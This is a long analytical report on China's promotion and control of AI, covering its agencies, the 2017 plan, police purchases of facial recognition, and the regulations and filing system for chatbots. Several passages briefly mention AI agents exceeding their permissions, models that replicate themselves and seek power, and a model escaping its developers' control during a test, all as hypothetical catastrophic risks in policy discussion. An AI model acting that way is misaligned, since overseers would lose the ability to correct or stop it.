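# China's state promotion of AI and its political content controls

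## The agencies, the vocabulary and the question

The Chinese government promotes artificial intelligence (AI) and controls its output. It sets national plans and adoption targets, subsidises computing power and invests public money in AI companies. It also requires companies to file public chatbots with the internet regulator before launch and to keep the chatbots' answers within the Chinese Communist Party's political line. These duties are spread across various plans, regulations and technical standards. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no single national law on AI, although the state planning agency had just promised to speed up work on one.

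Official texts have also begun to mention the danger that AI might escape human control. People who study Chinese policy disagree about whether the state would hold back a model for that reason as firmly as it acts against unwelcome answers about Taiwan.

### Who does what

The Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, set the direction. The State Council issues the major plans, including the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI Plus initiative of 2025, and the agencies below it write nearly all the regulations. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes in his mid-2026 guide to this bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, that real power lies with the Party, which works through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside the state bodies. He calls parts of his account informed speculation, because outsiders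 see little of the internal politics.

The planning, industry and science ministries promote AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, coordinates this work. By Sheehan's account, the leadership gave it that task after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed how far Chinese firms had fallen behind, but never announced the decision. One sign of the NDRC's role is that since mid-2023 it has signed regulations second, directly after the internet regulator. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, rank in the signing order affects budgets and careers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the use of AI in factories and does much of the technical work behind the rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the 2017 plan, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mainly advised the leadership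 and funded large projects.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices content. It leads the writing and enforcement of the binding rules on AI, and its standards committee, TC260, writes the tests that AI services must pass. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places the CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, whereas Sheehan describes it as the office of a separate Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff Cai Qi now chairs. In both accounts, the main AI regulator is a Party body that originally dealt with online information.

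Two more ministries matter for dangerous models. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles export controls. The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

Provinces and cities do much of the spending. Singer and Sheehan write that after 2017, these local governments drew up their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered generous subsidies, competing with one another for companies and talent. Beijing often steers this money by encouragement. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), for example, encourages local governments to hand out "compute vouchers", which repay part of a firm's bill for rented computing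 power.

The same document shows how far the agencies' roles overlap. The CAC, which censors chatbots, joined MOFCOM and six other agencies in issuing this plan to spread AI through manufacturing, which calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) by 2027. The NDRC, the growth agency, in turn spoke for the coming AI law on 3 November 2026. Its official Wang Ruomeng promised rules covering areas from data to computing resources, along with "sandboxes" in which firms may experiment under looser rules, and said that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) left open whether responsibility for AI safety lies with the CAC, the NDRC or some new body.

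### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". A translator's note to the MIIT document defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. Chinese drafters don't have to choose between the two, but English translators do, and their choice affects what English readers think the text is about. For example, the Chinese drafters of the standard for chatbots gave their draft the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "safety" in most of the text.

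A reader would not guess the contents from either English word. CSET's introduction to a closely related standard points out that some of the thirty-odd listed risks are familiar in any country, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, while others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and history. *Anquan* also has a political sense. Decoding China, a reference work on Chinese political terms, quotes the definition of state security in the National Security Law of 2015, which begins with threats to "the state's power to govern" and mentions the welfare of the people only later. A Chinese official who praises AI *anquan* may therefore mean protection against industrial accidents, hackers, chatbots that contradict the Party, or all three.

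This ambiguity has already caused a dispute. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer read as evidence that developers in China and the West agree on guarding against catastrophe. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, objected that ten of the signatories had also helped draft the CAC's 2025 standards, which put violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official list of values, at the top of their list of risks. The overlap is good evidence of what the companies must do by law but weaker evidence of what they meant by the pledge, since a company can worry about both catastrophe and political content.

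The vocabulary of control is also ambiguous. Officials want AI to be *kekong* (可控, controllable) and warn of *shikong* (失控, loss of control). In AI safety research, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, but Chinese usage is wider. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, on Xi's July 2026 address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Sheehan (2026) explains that in the 2010s "controllable" vaguely meant that the state should control its own AI technology. In the early 2020s some texts began to use it for humanity's control over AI, and officials now also use it for industrial control. Sheehan also cautions that "emergency response systems" may not mean preparation for a runaway model, since China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with forbidden content.

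### Development and security

Chinese leaders say that promotion and control belong together. Xi said in 2014 that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the analyst Graham Webster (2026) connects this idea to the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, treats equal emphasis as a fundamental principle of Chinese cyberspace governance. A Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated the phrase in September 2026 when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings of extinction, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The "security" in this phrase is again *anquan*, and English translations can get the phrase wrong. One of Sheehan's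 notes translates it as equal emphasis on "safety and security", which leaves out development.

The formula has no rule for cases where development and security conflict, and it doesn't specify how much growth the state would give up to remove a given risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, an official catalogue of AI risks, lists the principle of equal emphasis first, followed immediately by an instruction to prioritise innovative development. Premier Li Qiang acknowledged at the World AI Conference in July 2025 that finding the balance "urgently requires further consensus", SpaceDaily reported. Some Chinese experts resolve the conflict by treating growth itself as a form of protection. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, for example, titled an analysis with a saying common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

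The balance between promoting AI and controlling it has shifted over time. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels weak. There were few rules from 2017 to early 2020. A crackdown on technology companies followed and lasted until late 2022, when ChatGPT and an economic slump led to a softer approach. Since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched the best American ones, confidence has been high but the economy has been poor, and they decline to predict which will have more influence on policy. Three completed periods are weak evidence for a general rule. But if the pattern holds even roughly, new restrictions on AI do not by themselves show that officials fear a catastrophe, because confidence has also led to restrictions.

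### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or the system's own behaviour. Examples would be a model that guided a terrorist through making a pandemic virus, or a system that copied itself from server to server and defeated every attempt to shut it down.

Most of what Chinese rules list under *anquan* is political harm, consumer harm or ordinary security problems. When a chatbot describes Taiwan's democratisation in terms the Party rejects, the harm is political. Consumer harms include biased output, leaked personal data and damage to a user's mental health. A hacked company network is bad, but it is an ordinary security problem because the victims can find the vulnerability and fix it.

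Cyber attacks and AI agents are borderline cases. A cyber attack on a power grid or on hospitals could kill many people if it spread far enough. A policy that three agencies issued in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. An agent that exceeds its permissions inside a firm is out of control in that sense, but an engineer can usually switch it off. The loss of control becomes a catastrophe only if nobody can ever switch the agent off.

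Other writers define catastrophic risk more broadly. China Media Project cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who includes AI's usefulness to authoritarian governments for shaping public opinion. That concern is serious, but the narrower definition lets us ask whether a system of censorship might also prevent catastrophes, which would make no sense if censorship itself counted as one.

### Three answers and how to tell them apart

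Would the state that censors chatbots also restrain AI models because they might cause a catastrophe? One answer is that the controls serve only political rule. China Media Project comes close to this view, citing mainly the CAC's standards. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) gives it more recent support, finding that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and content and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far with them. It is more hopeful about cooperation against people who would misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, so this answer may fit the risk of losing control of AI better than the risk of misuse.

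A second possibility is that the state has built the means to restrain dangerous models but lacks the will to use them. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the CAC's algorithm registry as a reusable tool that officials could build later regulations on. Beijing can also stop companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify, but as of August 2026 it had let them release the strongest ones. Webster infers that officials did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk. His inference is sound, but officials may still be ready to stop a more dangerous model.

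The remaining answer is that China is becoming willing to restrain AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks even as it invested heavily in AI. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, quotes official documents on AI that replicates itself and seeks power. Sheehan also sees the CAC and its subordinate bodies moving beyond political content over the past two years, toward the risks of cyber attacks, agents and loss of human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, makes the most hopeful case. However, it is a compilation of statements, which are easy for a government to make.

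Five questions help to separate these answers. They run roughly from cheap evidence to expensive.

1. Does an official text name the catastrophic risk? The wording has to be specific enough that it cannot refer to political disorder or a faulty production line. Such words do count for something, since officials across the system cite Xi's phrases in regulatory fights and grant applications, as Sheehan observes. But a named risk is compatible with all three answers.

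2. Does a binding duty attach to it? A framework of recommendations leaves companies free to ignore it; a regulation or a mandatory standard does not. The duty must also be precise. Singer and Sheehan give the counter-example of a 2022 rule that told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague for anyone to enforce.

3. Does a required test measure it? If a model can pass every compulsory test without anyone checking whether it would help a user make a pathogen, regulators will not know which models to stop. This question bears most directly on whether the state already has the means. A filing system that can block a launch is of limited use against a danger that nobody measures.

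4. Has a regulator stopped anyone on that ground? The stated ground matters as much as the stop. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to surrender their passports in 2025, a severe restriction on a leading AI company, but the reason was their access to possible state secrets. There is a limit to what this question can settle, because an official can also stop a release with a private word that leaves no public record.

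5. Did the state accept a cost in growth or adoption? It has done so for other purposes. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 the government fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions. In November 2026 the State Council called for caution in bringing AI into labour-intensive industries, to protect jobs, according to Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*. Beijing will evidently pay for political control, and says it will slow adoption to keep people in work. A comparable sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe would be the strongest evidence that a will to restrain exists.

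## The 2017 plan and how local governments carried it out, 2017 to 2022

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It presented AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of growth, and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan described China as a world leader in speech and image recognition, but acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips and had too few first-rate researchers.

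The plan has three steps, each with a target for the output of the "core" AI industry and a larger one for related industries.

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced level worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws and regulations; capacity to assess and control AI security |
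| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

To meet the core targets, the industry would have to grow by a little over 20 per cent a year from 2020 to 2030. The drafters never defined which companies belong to the core industry or to related industries.

The 2017 plan set out four basic principles. "Technology-led" means long-term support for research that might give China a first-mover advantage. Under "systems layout", officials are to plan projects, research bases and training together, and to use the socialist system's power to concentrate resources. Under "market-dominant", companies choose the technical route and take the lead on product standards, while the government plans, supports, regulates and writes the ethical rules. Under "open-source and open", companies,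 universities and laboratories are to share their work, including through two-way transfers between civilian and military research. In 2017 the phrase referred to shared software platforms and tools, and officials applied it to open-weight models much later.

### Law, safety and control in the text

The title of the plan's chapter on law calls for laws, regulations and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI". The chapter proposes research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and accountability, and gives priority to safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots so that companies can bring these products into use quickly. A separate, stricter passage on supervision calls for oversight of algorithms from design to use, test methods and security certification, and tougher discipline against data abuse, privacy violations and immoral conduct. None of this bound companies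 in 2017, because the State Council set no penalties and left the actual rules for later.

The word "controllable" occurs three times in the translation of the plan. The plan first calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development despite several challenges: changes in employment, effects on legal and social theories, violations of privacy and difficulties in international relations. A later passage on research and industry says China is to occupy the "technological commanding heights" while its applications stay "secure and controllable". Only the third use concerns the long term. There, the plan calls for regulators to focus on employment in the near term and "social ethics" in the long term, so that AI remains secure and controllable.

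The long-term risk that the State Council named was to social ethics. The plan may go further in a sentence on international cooperation, which lists "robot alienation" among the common problems that countries should study. In Marxist usage, alienation means that something people have made comes to dominate them, so the phrase could refer to machines escaping human control. But the plan does not explain the phrase or attach any duty to it. It also calls for "solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios" without describing an emergency. As Sheehan describes, "controllable" had a vague sense in the 2010s, which is another reason not to read these passages as early warnings of catastrophe.

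The 2017 plan contains no rules on the political content of AI output. The state's political interest in AI at the time was in using it to keep society stable. According to the plan, AI would detect "group cognition and psychological changes" in time for officials to react, and would play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining stability. The plan calls for video analysis, biometric identification and intelligent police products, and for trials of AI-based public security in cities and neighbourhoods.

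### From Beijing to the prefectures

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, described Chinese planning as a cascade in which the leadership identifies the main problem of the period and each layer below works on the smaller problems that follow from it. They thought the AI plan read like a wish list, with many goals and little on how to reach them apart from spending money. They also suspected that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had backed the plan partly to stay relevant. But they warned against dismissing it as paperwork, because officials had committed real political capital to it and would put considerable resources behind it.

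The State Council told departments to divide up the tasks, name the units responsible and assess progress every year. Within five months, MIIT issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows that it was much more specific than the State Council's plan. By 2020, facial recognition in complex moving scenes was to detect more than 97 per cent of faces and identify more than 90 per cent correctly. Speech recognition in Chinese was to reach 96 per cent accuracy, and translation between Chinese and English 85 per cent. Chips for training AI in data centres were to perform 128 trillion operations a second. MIIT named video surveillance among the uses it wanted to expand.

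Local governments supplied most of the money and land. MIIT encouraged them to invest more and promised to help suitable areas build clusters of AI companies around their existing strengths, but it set no provincial quotas. The 2017 plan called for national pilot projects in places that already had a good base in AI. Officials there would try out new policies, regulations and training schemes, and Beijing would then spread those that other places could copy. The plan also called for industrial parks and start-up incubators. Testing policies locally limits the damage from a bad one, but this method also favours places that were already ahead, which makes it hard to tell later what pilot status achieved.

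The government also chose large companies to lead "open innovation platforms", which were meant to pool resources and speed up commercial use. MacroPolo's *The Plan* lists Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice. It attributes these assignments to the 2017 plan, although the plan's text names no company.

Competition for promotion may explain why a mayor would spend heavily on AI without an order to do so. Economists have long used such competition among officials to explain part of China's growth, and *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) cites their work. If superiors reward visible growth, a local leader gains when an AI park or a well-known company opens during his term, while the cost of a failed subsidy may fall on his successor. The theory fits Singer and Sheehan's account of local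 governments outbidding one another for companies after 2017. It also suggests that local officials had little reason to slow a company down over a distant risk.

### Which targets were met

The output targets are a poor test of the plan's success. The State Council set them in July 2017, and that December MIIT still listed a statistics system for the AI industry as something to be built. The core industry has no agreed definition, so whether it passed 150 billion yuan in 2020 or 400 billion in 2025 depends largely on who is counting and what they include.

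The technological aims are easier to judge. China met the aim of keeping pace in facial recognition, where its companies took the top four places for accuracy in a ranking by the US government's standards institute. It has also overtaken other countries in highly cited AI research, according to VoxChina, which publishes economists' research on China. MacroPolo finds substantial progress in commercial applications, patents and talent but continuing weakness in basic research and advanced chips, though it gives no figures. China fell short most clearly in language technology, which the 2017 plan had placed last among its eight key technologies. Chinese companies lagged when ChatGPT appeared and caught up only with DeepSeek, just in time for the second deadline. Whether China met the 2025 aim for law depends on whether regulations such as the 2023 rules on generative AI count, or only a national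 law.

The plan probably did not cause most of this. When the State Council published it, it already claimed that China led in speech and image recognition. Creemers and colleagues predicted at the time that private companies, which held the data and could pay for the best people, would put China among the leaders in several applications by 2030 with or without a government plan. Police and other agencies had been buying more facial recognition every year since 2013. Local officials did learn from the plan that spending on AI would please Beijing, and that probably sped things up, but nobody can confirm this by observing the same cities without the plan.

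### Police purchases of facial recognition

The best evidence on how promotion and political control interact comes from these police purchases. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether the purchases helped the government suppress unrest and helped the companies innovate. If both are true, promotion and political control strengthen each other.

They analyzed data by prefecture, the tier of local government below the province. From GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports, they took records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. In one contract, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. They also counted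 the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered with MIIT.

Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. About 18 more incidents in a prefecture (one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures vary) led to roughly 0.7 more police contracts in the next quarter, a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations. The average prefecture had 2.4 incidents and 1.7 contracts a quarter. Unrest and police spending might have a common cause, such as a booming local economy, so the economists also predicted unrest from local weather combined with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. Thunder or rain can change whether people protest on a given day but should have no direct effect on police contracts. With this method, the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

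Because police buy AI where unrest is common, the economists tested whether it worked by comparing how much unrest the same favourable weather produced in prefectures with different stocks of police AI. A stock one standard deviation larger weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by at least half where police had also bought cameras. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments explain the result. The economists also checked whether ambitious local leaders might explain it, using each leader's age, tenure and rank to estimate the chance of promotion, and found no clear pattern. That check covered only the suppression of unrest, so ambition may still have driven local spending on AI.

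The companies gained too. Beraja and colleagues followed them before and after their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, they had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, a 49 per cent increase, and about five of these were for commercial customers. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract, in places with similar unrest, was with a non-police body. Companies without contracts did not appear to lose out.

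Data is one likely reason. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman model a company that makes commercial software, *q*<sub>c</sub>, and government software, *q*<sub>g</sub>:

*q*<sub>c</sub> = *F*<sub>c</sub>(*d*<sub>g</sub>, *d*<sub>p</sub>, *s*, *n*<sub>c</sub>) and *q*<sub>g</sub> = *F*<sub>g</sub>(*d*<sub>g</sub>, *d*<sub>p</sub>, *s*, *n*<sub>g</sub>)

A company can use government data, private data and shared tools for its government and commercial products at the same time, but it has to divide staff and equipment between them. A police contract therefore helps the commercial products if the data it provides is worth more to them than the staff and equipment it ties up. To isolate the effect of the data, the study compared companies with police contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras, where contracts provided more data, to those with contracts in prefectures with few. The companies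 with data-rich contracts went on to release about two more commercial products over three years than the others. Both groups had won police work, so connections and prestige are less likely to explain the difference.

Some of the estimates are fragile. The weather method uses random draws, and across 100 of them the median effect of unrest on purchases was 0.24, well below the published 0.35 to 0.38. The calming effect of police AI is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level in the basic version, but reaches the usual 5 per cent level after adjusting for population. When the economists compared police contracts with other government contracts and adjusted for company size and contract value, the gain fell from about 10 products to four and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They reply that this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since money is one of the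 things a contract provides, and the weather-based version of the same comparison remains significant.

The measures have other limits. The economists inferred a political motive from the timing of a contract rather than observing it directly. New software products are mostly small improvements, and a study of facial recognition alone cannot show whether talent and money left other fields. Chinese censors may also have kept some unrest out of the news, though results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of incident. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. Their results are also not evidence that the 2017 plan worked, because the method filters out anything that affected the whole country in the same quarter.

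Still, two separate studies suggest that the state's demand for surveillance helped the facial recognition industry, and I would not expect that basic finding to be overturned.

Surveillance gave officials a reason to want better AI and no reason to hold it back. Censorship may work differently, because a chatbot company has to remove forbidden material from its data and answers, whereas a facial-recognition company received data from the police. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) weighs the benefit of surveillance data against the harm that censorship and control do to creativity, the flow of information and scientists' freedom to choose their research.

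## Rules for algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, 2021 to 2023

Unlike facial recognition, software that chooses or writes what people read can spread ideas that the Party wants to suppress. Between 2021 and 2023, the CAC led the drafting of three regulations on such software, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The generative AI regulation is the legal basis of the chatbot filing system.

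### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC and three other agencies finished the first regulation at the end of 2021, during the crackdown on technology companies, and it took effect in March 2022. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, counts investigative journalism among the influences on China's AI rules. In 2020, for example, the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery platforms' software kept shortening the time couriers had for each trip, until many ran red lights to keep up.

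The regulation applies to companies that use algorithms to recommend online information to users in China. According to a 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun, it covers software that personalises a feed, ranks items, filters search results, dispatches work or generates content. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must offer minors a mode that limits content and time. They may not exploit a customer's habits to charge an unreasonably different price. They must also publish the basic principles and purpose of their algorithms, but according to a 2025 review on the legal site Mondaq, one group of companies did so only in August of that year, under guidance from Beijing's internet regulator. The video app Douyin used diagrams and formulas in its explanation.

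Companies have stricter duties if they run algorithms with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". They must file these algorithms with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. The CAC took the quoted phrase from a 2018 rule on forums, blogs, live streams and similar services. The phrase covers algorithms that can influence what people think or whether they gather, but not those that are dangerous only in other ways.

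### Deep synthesis

Deep synthesis is the official term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The internet company Tencent had promoted it as a neutral substitute for "deepfake". Sheehan names face-swap apps as another influence on the rules. One of them, Zao, let users put their faces on film actors and became a national hit within days in 2019.

The deep synthesis regulation took effect in January 2023. It binds the companies that offer deep synthesis services and the "technical supporters" that supply them with tools. Both must file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion, and the companies must also label synthetic content. Because the regulation covers generated text, it applied to chatbots before the CAC had written any rules specifically for them. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store relied on the regulation when it announced the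 removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. Han Kun quotes the store's operator as saying that the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China.

### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI and gave the public until 10 May to comment. The CAC and six other agencies, including the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 13 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They differ from the draft, as translated by DigiChina, on several important points.

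| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers can ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers take "effective measures" to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | For services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
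| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to regulators (Art. 14) |
| User profiling | Banned (Art. 11) | No ban |
| Support for innovation | One article, on home-grown technology and trusted software, tools, computing and data (Art. 3) | Three articles, on lighter regulation, wider use, shared data and computing power (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

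No company could have met the draft's duties on truth, because language models sometimes invent facts and their developers train them on more web text than anyone can check. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe the change from the draft to the final measures as a move from responsibility for results to responsibility for conduct. A provider can now produce a false answer without breaching Article 4's duty on accuracy if it made a real effort to avoid one.

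The rules on forbidden output changed less. Providers no longer have a three-month deadline to prevent a repeat, as Sun and Zeng note, but Article 14 still requires them to correct the model through further training and adds a duty to report.

The CAC relaxed the accuracy requirement, which was technically impossible to meet. It did not soften the political duties in the same way, although they are also hard for a language model to meet. Providers still have to uphold core socialist values and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism. The final text dropped a ban on anything that "may upset economic order or social order", but it added bans on content that harms "the nation's image" or social stability.

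The drafters also removed one of the few references to a dangerous capability. Article 19 of the draft required a provider to suspend or cut off a user who wrote malicious software with its product. The final text refers only to "illegal activities", which can still include writing malicious software, and allows the provider to respond with a warning. Neither version mentions biological or chemical weapons, or a model that people cannot control.

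Article 3 repeats the familiar formula on development and security and adds a commitment to "tolerant and cautious" management. Article 6 promotes public platforms for training data and more efficient use of computing resources. This new language on innovation creates no enforceable right for companies, but the growth ministries can cite it if the CAC proposes something stricter.

Sun and Zeng think several of the changes came from industry and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, research institutes attached to MIIT, and four companies that made their names in facial recognition (SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk). This evidence is indirect because it rests partly on public statements, which they used in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* to infer what the comments probably contained.

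Pressure may also have come from inside the government. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) attributed the looser text to the need to compete for leadership in AI. Jia and Wang's *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (2023) noted that the final text appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang had encouraged the big technology companies and the NDRC had endorsed some of their projects. But the CAC had approved the Measures internally on 23 May, seven weeks earlier. Unless the other ministries rewrote the text after that, the premier's encouragement did not cause the revision but reflected the same change in attitude.

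### The exemption for research and internal use

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China, including from abroad. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

The draft was less clear about whether the rules covered laboratories. In DigiChina's English version they would have, because the draft applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to services to the public. The Chinese sentence can also refer only to those who develop or use such products to serve the public, and PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reads it this way. The final text dropped the word "develop" from the rule and put the exemption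 in writing.

It is less clear whether the Measures cover sales between businesses. PwC reads them as covering only companies that serve the public directly, but Article 22 counts a company that provides its service through a programming interface (API) as a provider. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion, posted on the CAC's WeChat account, that supports both internal use of generative AI and its supply between exempt organisations.

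If a Chinese company trained a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, the Measures would not require it to tell the regulator about the model during training and testing. Its staff could use the model for their own research, and the company could probably supply it to another firm for internal use. The rules on training data bind only "providers", so they would not apply until the company offered a public service. Even then, the company could file a weaker version for the public and keep the stronger one to itself. If someone stole a copy of the model, or if it escaped its developers' control during a test, a catastrophe could begin before anyone had to file.

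Cybersecurity, data and other laws still apply to such a company, and later proposals cover more research. In August 2025, MIIT and other agencies published draft ethics rules that would require developers of certain highly autonomous decision systems to undergo a second review by experts, according to Mondaq. Sun and Zeng note that a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also covered more than public services, though the general AI law remains unfinished.

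The exemption greatly lightens developers' burden at the research stage, according to the Chinese version of an analysis by Han Kun (2023). It also makes sense for a regulator of public speech, since a model the public cannot use has little effect on public opinion. But it is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe, because it covers the period when a developer first finds out what a model can do, which is when stopping the model would be easiest.

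The Measures also regulate services, not the model files themselves. As Webster notes, China's rules are unusually well developed for services hosted in the country, but people can in theory run an open-weight model on their own equipment. For the most capable models, that equipment can cost millions of dollars, so fewer people can avoid the rules this way.

### How a company files

The draft required an assessment before launch. Article 17 of the final text leaves out the word "before", but regulators treat clearance as a condition of launch, and Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* describes it as one. A company goes through five steps to get clearance.

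1. It decides whether its service has public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation. The Measures do not define the phrase. Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, advises that almost any generative service open to the public may qualify, including translation tools and coding assistants. The guide's publisher helps companies enter the Chinese market, so it has some interest in a broad reading.

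2. It works out which procedure applies. A company that has built or fine-tuned a model, or runs one independently, needs a full filing. An app that simply calls a model already on the CAC's list needs only a lighter registration.

3. It carries out the security assessment, which includes a technical test of the model's answers.

4. It submits its papers to the cyberspace office of its province or city. The local office handles registrations itself. For a full filing it reviews the application and sends it on to the CAC in Beijing.

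5. If the CAC approves, it issues a filing number and publishes the service's name. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the company should then show the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. Article 17 refers to the algorithm regulation, which gives regulators 30 working days once an algorithm filing is complete, but that limit does not cover the whole approval process for a chatbot. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect. These companies may have begun preparing well before August, so their cases are a poor guide to the usual wait. The CAC's latest notice gives no waiting times.

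A filing is closely tied to a particular service. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was cleared for iPhones on 8 July 2026. The version for tablets and laptops needed a separate registration, which Shanghai's regulator announced on 9 November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). The features run partly on Alibaba's Qwen model, and Alibaba expected them to reach users in December.

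The number of cleared services has grown quickly. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 totals are those figures minus the services added in 2025. The June count comes from Sabio, the August count from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest count from the CAC.

| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Apps and functions registered locally |
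|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

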